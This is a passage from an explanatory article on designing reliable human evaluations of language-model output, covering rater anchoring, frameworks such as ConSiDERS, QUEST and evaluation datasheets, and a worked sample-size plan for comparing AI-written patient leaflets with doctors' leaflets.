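| Clumsy | 70% | 95% | 90% |
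| Polished | 50% | 30% | 34% |
| All | 60% | 62.5% | 62% |

With the judge's help, the rater does slightly better overall but catches far fewer of the polished errors. Reporting only the total would make this look like an improvement. Showing the rater the judge's verdict also undermines any later test of the judge against the rater's answers, because a rater who copies the verdict 80% of the time will agree with it at least 80% of the time.

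Explanations have a similar weakness. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Si and co-authors in which people checked claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or Wikipedia passages. People given explanations were faster than those given passages and about as accurate overall, but they were less accurate when the explanation was wrong. In another experiment Yazan and colleagues cite, people answering medical questions with AI help did worse than people without it, even though those with AI help could also search the web.

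A critique, in which a model lists possible flaws in an answer, should be safer if it points to something the rater can check. A rater can confirm in a few seconds that a quotation doesn't appear in the passage, but can't verify a bare claim that the answer is wrong. Debate adds a second model that argues for the opposite answer. This might have helped Wen and colleagues' raters, who saw arguments for only one side. But a critic can invent flaws, and two fluent arguments may be no easier to judge than one if raters can't check the evidence.

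Specific suggestions have worked fairly well for experts. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), translation specialists revised error marks made earlier by a person or an automatic system, and the ratings improved in both cases. Starting from automatic marks instead of from scratch saved 12% of the time for Chinese to English, but only 2% for English to German. The main benefit therefore came from a second look at the text rather than from saving time. Specialists who can see the source text are also well placed to reject bad marks, so crowdworkers might not do as well.

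Helping raters find evidence can also fail. Krishna and colleagues used software to highlight source sentences that seemed to match each part of a summary. The highlights were useful only when the summary was mostly correct or copied much of its wording from the source. Raters most need help with false claims, but these often have no matching sentence in the source, so the software has nothing useful to highlight.

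Asking raters for their verdict before showing them the model's avoids anchoring, but gives them no help with the hard part. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* proposes instead that experts decide what information a good answer to each question must contain, and that a model search the answers for it. This uses the experts' knowledge of the subject while sparing them the repetitive reading. The post doesn't report measurements of how well this works. A model can mistake a contradiction for a match, so people would still need to check a sample of the answers, preferably before seeing what the model decided.

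## Frameworks for planning a reliable human evaluation

Anyone planning a human evaluation has to decide who the raters will be, what they will judge, how many answers they will see and what counts as a good result. A good choice on one point can't make up for a bad one on another. For example, expert raters won't find many factual errors if they have only a minute per answer. Several research groups have therefore proposed frameworks that cover the planning or reporting of a whole study.

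### ConSiDERS: six pillars and 35 questions

Elangovan and colleagues based their framework, ConSiDERS-The-Human, on user experience research, which studies how people perceive and use products. Researchers in that field found that an attractive design makes a product seem more useful, so they measure how well people can use a product separately from how much they like it. Elangovan and colleagues argue that fluent language likewise makes a model's output seem more useful. They want evaluators of language models to work with user experience researchers and psychologists.

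Few human evaluations of language technology seem to use methods from usability and user-experience research. A search of 20 years of papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, found 238 with "human" and "eval" in the title. Only 16 of these (7%) had a term such as "usability" or "user experience" in the title or abstract. The search is a rough measure, since a paper can use these methods without naming them there.

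Their finding that 9 of 19 medical papers judged factual correctness or completeness on a Likert scale is also weaker than it sounds. They selected the papers by searching for the word "Likert", so the figure doesn't measure how common the practice is in medical research. Some of their classifications are debatable too, since one of the nine papers used a questionnaire about a chatbot's usability and another graded essays by school marking criteria. The sample does show that the practice appears in leading journals.

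The framework has six pillars, and its checklist has 35 questions.

| Pillar | What evaluators should do | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Make the results repeatable, with clear guidelines, simple tasks, and enough suitable raters | 16 |
| Scoring criteria | Judge fluency, coherence, relevance and factuality, plus qualities specific to the field | 3 |
| Differentiating | Choose test cases that separate strong models from weak ones and resemble real use | 4 |
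| User experience | Allow for raters' biases and inconsistency, and test whether the output helps people | 5 |
| Responsible | Test the model for safety, privacy and bias, and consider who the raters are | 4 |
| Scalability | Save money and time, for example by automating part of the work | 3 |

The consistency pillar is the most detailed. Elangovan and colleagues use an example from Pradhan and co-authors to show how unclear a simple instruction can be. Raters asked whether a picture contains a dog may wonder whether a toy dog, a wolf, or a dog partly out of the frame counts. Pradhan and co-authors suggest having some workers look for ambiguous cases, then adding rulings on a few of them to the instructions before the real task starts. Elangovan and colleagues also want researchers to test the usability of the rating task, because raters who can't remember a long guide will be slow and inconsistent.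 They advise asking one question per task so that one answer doesn't influence another.

The differentiating pillar concerns the test questions. If they are so easy that every model gets nearly all of them right, even perfect raters can't show which model is better. Public test sets can also be unreliable, because models may have seen them during training or the reference answers may be wrong. Elangovan and colleagues cite research that found unsupported content in over 75% of the reference summaries in XSum, a popular collection of news summaries.

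Under the responsible pillar, researchers have to consider whether their raters resemble the wider population, but fewer than 3% of papers report their raters' demographics. The scalability pillar covers the use of LLM judges. Elangovan and colleagues point out that this use is circular, because developers validate the judges against human ratings, which therefore have to be sound first.

The checklist is a useful reminder of what can go wrong, but many of its questions set no standard for a good answer. The answer to "Is it possible to include more evaluators?" is nearly always yes, and a team can say so and still use only three. The pillars can also conflict. Giving each question its own task may make ratings more consistent, but it costs more, and the framework has no rule for when the extra consistency is worth the money. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the framework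 to a particular use may take trial and error.

### QUEST: a framework built from past practice

Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) based *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* on a review of 142 studies, most of which were small. Studies of patient education had a median of four raters and 48 outputs. Studies of clinical decision support, where mistakes can be especially dangerous, had a median of two raters and 22 outputs. Only 29% of the studies reported that raters didn't know whether a text came from a model or a person, and 56% gave no information about this.

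The QUEST framework groups 17 qualities under five headings: information quality, understanding and reasoning, style, safety, and user trust. A team first defines the model's purpose, its users and the criteria for success, then picks the qualities that matter for that use. Clarity and empathy might matter in a leaflet for patients, for instance, but not in a summary for doctors. The team then trains the raters, collects their scores and checks how closely they agree. If agreement is low, experts revise the guidelines and the raters repeat the process. Finally, the team calculates a mean or median score for each quality.

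QUEST is more specific than ConSiDERS about how many raters and outputs to use. Tam and colleagues recommend six raters for clinical uses and four for education or research, though in one example they recommend at least seven. They also recommend at least 130 outputs for decision support and for answering patients' questions, and 100 for most other uses. However, they took the numbers of outputs from the 75th percentile of the studies they reviewed, which reflects what researchers could manage rather than what they needed to detect a difference.

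The instruction to retrain raters until they agree, for example until kappa reaches 0.7, is riskier. Retraining can clear up a misunderstanding, but it can also teach raters to defer to the most confident colleague. If raters score the same outputs again after discussing them, the final kappa partly measures how well they remember the discussion. It would be safer to train them on practice items and then measure agreement on new ones.

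### Deciding what to measure

A team can follow every step in QUEST without defining "accurate". Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators should define such terms before they design a task. They adapt a framework that political scientists use to measure contested ideas such as democracy.

The framework separates four things that researchers often conflate. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word such as "accuracy". The systematized concept is one explicit definition that specifies what to look for in a text. The measurement instruments are the guidelines, raters and scoring rules that apply this definition, and the measurements are the resulting scores.

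Wallach and colleagues say that machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. For example, two well-known tests for stereotypes in language models relied on crowdworkers but defined a stereotype only broadly, so each worker had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counted as one.

An explicit definition also lets people without technical training object to it. In another example, the researchers define demeaning text by patterns such as comparing a group to animals. People with disabilities might point out that the list leaves out calling them "inspirational". The omission would be much harder for them to notice in a classifier's code.

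Wallach and colleagues then list seven kinds of validity, each providing a different sort of evidence that the scores mean what researchers think they mean. The table applies them to a score for the accuracy of medical leaflets.

| Kind of validity | A possible check |
|---|---|
| Face | Do doctors and patients find the definition and task reasonable? |
| Content | Does the score cover missing warnings as well as false claims? |
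| Convergent | Does it match a slower, more thorough check by specialists? |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from a score for readability? |
| Hypothesis | Does it fall when someone adds errors to a leaflet? |
| Predictive | Do patients make more mistakes after reading low-scoring leaflets? |
| Consequential | Would writers leave out useful advice to get a better score? |

Discriminant validity is the type of validity most relevant to fluency. If accuracy scores rise and fall with readability scores, raters may be judging the prose rather than the accuracy. Hosking and colleagues in effect tested for this with mismatched answers, and the raters failed the test. A correlation alone isn't proof, though, since careful writers may produce text that is both clearer and more accurate.

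Measurement theory is the best starting point of the three, because adding raters cannot fix a study that measures the wrong thing. But it offers little practical help in deciding how large a study should be or how much time raters need. Wallach and colleagues also admit that there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough, except that higher stakes demand more.

### Recording what happened

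Datasheets help other researchers understand how an evaluation worked, which is often unclear. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues called for standard definitions and evaluation sheets after finding that researchers used so many methods, and so many names for the qualities they measured, that their results were hard to compare.

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) is a form that researchers complete for each experiment. It covers the systems, the raters and their training, what the raters saw, and how the researchers processed the responses. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) revised the questions and instructions so that different people would fill in the form more consistently.

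*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) points out that researchers can answer most of the form's questions before they collect any data. This makes the form useful for planning too. A team that has to write down the statistical power of its sample, meaning the chance of detecting a difference of a given size, may discover that the sample is too small while there is still time to enlarge it. But a completed form doesn't guarantee a good design, because researchers can fully document a poor one, such as having three tired raters score accuracy from 1 to 5.

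The checklists that major conferences require have a similar limit. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) identified 22 recurring concerns in 257 papers about evaluation. The ACL checklist for language technology covered eight of them, and the checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, covered six. Both include questions about the instructions given to human participants and how much they were paid, but neither has a specific question about construct validity, which is whether a test measures the intended ability. Dhar and colleagues propose additional questions to fill such gaps.

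### Where the frameworks conflict

All of these approaches favour deciding on criteria in advance, choosing raters to suit the task and describing the method fully. They differ most on how to judge accuracy.

| Framework | Accuracy | Number of raters and outputs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConSiDERS | Check separate facts and avoid Likert scales | More is better, but no target | Few rules for trade-offs |
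| QUEST | Compare with correct answers or use a Likert scale | Specific targets | Little protection against fluency bias |
| Measurement theory | Define it first, then choose a method | No target | Little practical detail |
| Datasheet | Record the chosen method | Record the numbers and the statistical power | A poor study can have a complete form |

ConSiDERS makes the stronger argument about Likert scales, because QUEST doesn't require raters to check individual claims before they score accuracy. QUEST allows Likert scales partly because past studies used them, but past use is weak evidence that they work.

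The frameworks also treat disagreement differently. Under QUEST, low agreement is a reason to retrain the raters. Elangovan and colleagues accept that agreement will be lower on difficult tasks and recommend looking at which items divide the raters. Wallach and colleagues add that people may disagree because the concept itself is contested. Retraining makes sense if a rater has misread the guidelines, but not if two medical authorities give conflicting advice.

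*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) introduces HUMAINE, a framework that takes voters' demographics into account to address unrepresentative samples. This should help with questions of taste, where the choice of voters can change the answer, but it matters less for questions such as whether a drug dose is correct. HUMAINE also uses a language model to analyse the conversations afterwards and help explain people's preferences, but not to replace their votes. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) relies mainly on automated benchmarks and matches the depth of an evaluation to what is at stake.

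### A plan for testing patient leaflets

None of the frameworks is enough alone, but a team can combine them, for example to help a hospital find out whether a model's patient leaflets are as accurate as a doctor's.

The team starts by defining a serious error as any false claim or omission that conflicts with national guidelines and could lead a patient to do something harmful. Its main measure is the share of leaflets with at least one serious error. Patients should comment on the definition, because they may know of dangers that doctors overlook, such as a leaflet that omits when it is safe to drive.

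The team also needs to define "a doctor". If one doctor writes every leaflet, the study can only measure that doctor's accuracy. The team therefore recruits at least 20 doctors who normally write such material and gives them their usual time and reference books. For each topic, one doctor writes a leaflet and the model writes another.

Patients score clarity and kindness separately. Testing whether they make better decisions after reading a leaflet requires a performance trial.

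Six pharmacists and doctors who wrote none of the leaflets check them for errors. Before they start, they must pass an exam that includes well-written false claims. Two of them judge each leaflet independently. They compare its claims one by one with the guidelines, then look for the warnings on a list the team wrote before seeing any leaflets. Finally, they read the whole leaflet in case true statements add up to a false impression.

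Raters shouldn't know who wrote each answer, and hiding this can take a lot of preparation. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a study of advice on bone stress injuries, put all the answers in the same format and removed reference lists and each model's typical opening and closing phrases.

### Testing the raters first

A pilot study on about 20 extra leaflets shows how long the task takes and which instructions are unclear. The team should also use it to measure how many errors the raters miss. To do this, the team plants serious errors in some of the leaflets, half of them in polished prose and half in clumsy prose, and compares how often raters catch the errors in each kind of prose.

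This comparison matters because a difference in the raters' catch rates can reverse the result. Suppose 10% of the doctors' leaflets and 15% of the model's contain one serious error each. If raters catch 80% of the doctors' errors but only 50% of the model's, because the model writes better, they will report errors in

0.80 × 10% = 8% of the doctors' leaflets and 0.50 × 15% = 7.5% of the model's.

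The model would seem slightly more accurate, although it made half as many mistakes again.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If raters find 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The team should therefore keep adding leaflets with planted errors during the main study, but leave them out of the final comparison.

### How many leaflets?

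"As accurate as a doctor" can't mean exactly as accurate, because no finite study could prove it. The team has to choose a margin Δ, the largest increase in serious errors that it would still accept. For an 80% chance of showing that two equally accurate sources differ by less than Δ, it can adapt the earlier formula for the size of a performance trial, putting p(1 − p) in place of σ²:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

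Here n is the number of leaflets from each source, and p is the share with a serious error. The table assumes that p is 10% and that two raters each spend half an hour on every leaflet.

| Topics, with two leaflets each | Smallest margin the study can test reliably | Raters' time |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 17 percentage points | 96 hours |
| 100 | 12 points | 200 hours |
| 141 | 10 points | 282 hours |
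| 564 | 5 points | 1,128 hours |

The top row matches the median number of outputs in the patient education studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, and the second matches their recommendation. Even with 100 topics, the team could only rule out a rise in serious errors from 10% to about 22%, and few hospitals would call leaflets with that large a rise "as accurate". The formula treats the two leaflets on a topic as independent. If doctors and the model tend to make serious errors on the same topics, a paired analysis will need fewer topics.

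Small studies are especially misleading when researchers take "no significant difference" to mean "equally good". Suppose raters find serious errors in 5 of 48 leaflets from the model and 5 of 48 from the source it is compared with. The difference in error rates is zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 percentage points in the model's favour to 12 against it. The team should conclude that the model is as accurate as the other source only if the whole interval lies below the largest increase in error rate it decided in advance to accept.

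When two raters disagree, a third expert can check the disputed claim against the guidelines. The team should keep the original verdicts and have raters re-rate a small sample two weeks later.

The final report should describe the doctors as carefully as the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, requires details that suit any comparison with people, including the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and what resources they had. Such details are often missing. *HumanVQA* (2026) describes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Of these reports, 49 gave a human baseline, but only one of those stated how much time the people had.

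A fair conclusion would be narrower than the hospital's original question. With 564 topics, the team might be able to say that the model's leaflets on those topics contained serious errors at most 5 percentage points more often than leaflets written by these doctors under normal working conditions. The share of leaflets with serious errors could still rise from 10% to 15%, so the hospital may want doctors to check the leaflets anyway.

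### Do the frameworks lead to better evaluations?

Good evidence supports some individual practices, such as using qualified raters, but no experiment seems to have compared studies planned with a whole framework to studies planned without one. Elangovan et al. and Wallach et al. wrote position papers, and the two QUEST case studies are hypothetical. Researchers could test this directly by giving several teams the same model outputs, with known errors, and randomly assigning half the teams to use a framework. They could then compare how many errors the teams found and whether the teams reached the same conclusions.

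Some research teams have adopted QUEST. The bone stress injury study chose seven of QUEST's qualities and had five experts rate five models. *Accuracy and Knowledge Base Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3*, a study of advice on weight-loss surgery, describes itself as closely aligned with QUEST, but it measured only quality of information directly. It captured reasoning in part, considered safety and trust only indirectly, and left out style. Citing a framework is therefore weak evidence that a team has followed it.

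Some researchers, particularly those who study reproducibility, have also used datasheets. ReproGen, a 2022 project in which teams repeated earlier evaluations, used the questions from Shimorina and Belz's form.

Choosing criteria from a framework doesn't ensure that raters can apply them. Oliveira and colleagues drew on QUEST for the qualities in their study of chatbot errors, but their evaluators still confused correctness with depth and bias. In Abeysinghe and Circi's *The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications*, an expert and a novice scored a chatbot's answers to 40 questions about education reports. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.52 for clarity and 0.12 for correctness. The low agreement on correctness suggests that a written definition and a five-point scale weren't enough to make scoring consistent, though two people with different levels of expertise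 are a poor basis for general conclusions. Separate scores for each quality may still tell a developer more than a single preference.

### Is the extra work worth it?

The most practical objection to these frameworks is the work and money they require. Shimorina and Belz (2022) acknowledge that filling in a detailed datasheet takes substantial work. Collecting enough ratings is usually much more expensive. At $60 an hour, the raters' time in the leaflet study would cost about $12,000 for 100 topics and $68,000 for 564, excluding what the hospital would pay doctors to write leaflets. Abeysinghe and Circi note that the expense of human evaluation often leads researchers to use samples that are too small.

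Wallach and colleagues reply that researchers who already think about their assumptions won't find it hard to write them down, and that they can use the framework without hiring social scientists. This is persuasive for definitions, which take little more than a few meetings, but less so for validation. Checking whether low-scoring leaflets lead patients to make mistakes, for example, would require another study.

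A team doesn't need the full plan for every decision. A developer choosing between two versions of a prompt needs only a clear definition of what is being rated and a few dozen outputs, with raters unaware of which version produced each one, because a wrong choice is easy to reverse. A hospital that wants to stop having doctors check leaflets needs much stronger evidence. If it can't afford a study large enough to test whether the model's accuracy is within an acceptable margin of a doctor's, it can still run a smaller one to find common errors, but it shouldn't use the result to claim that the model is as accurate as a doctor.
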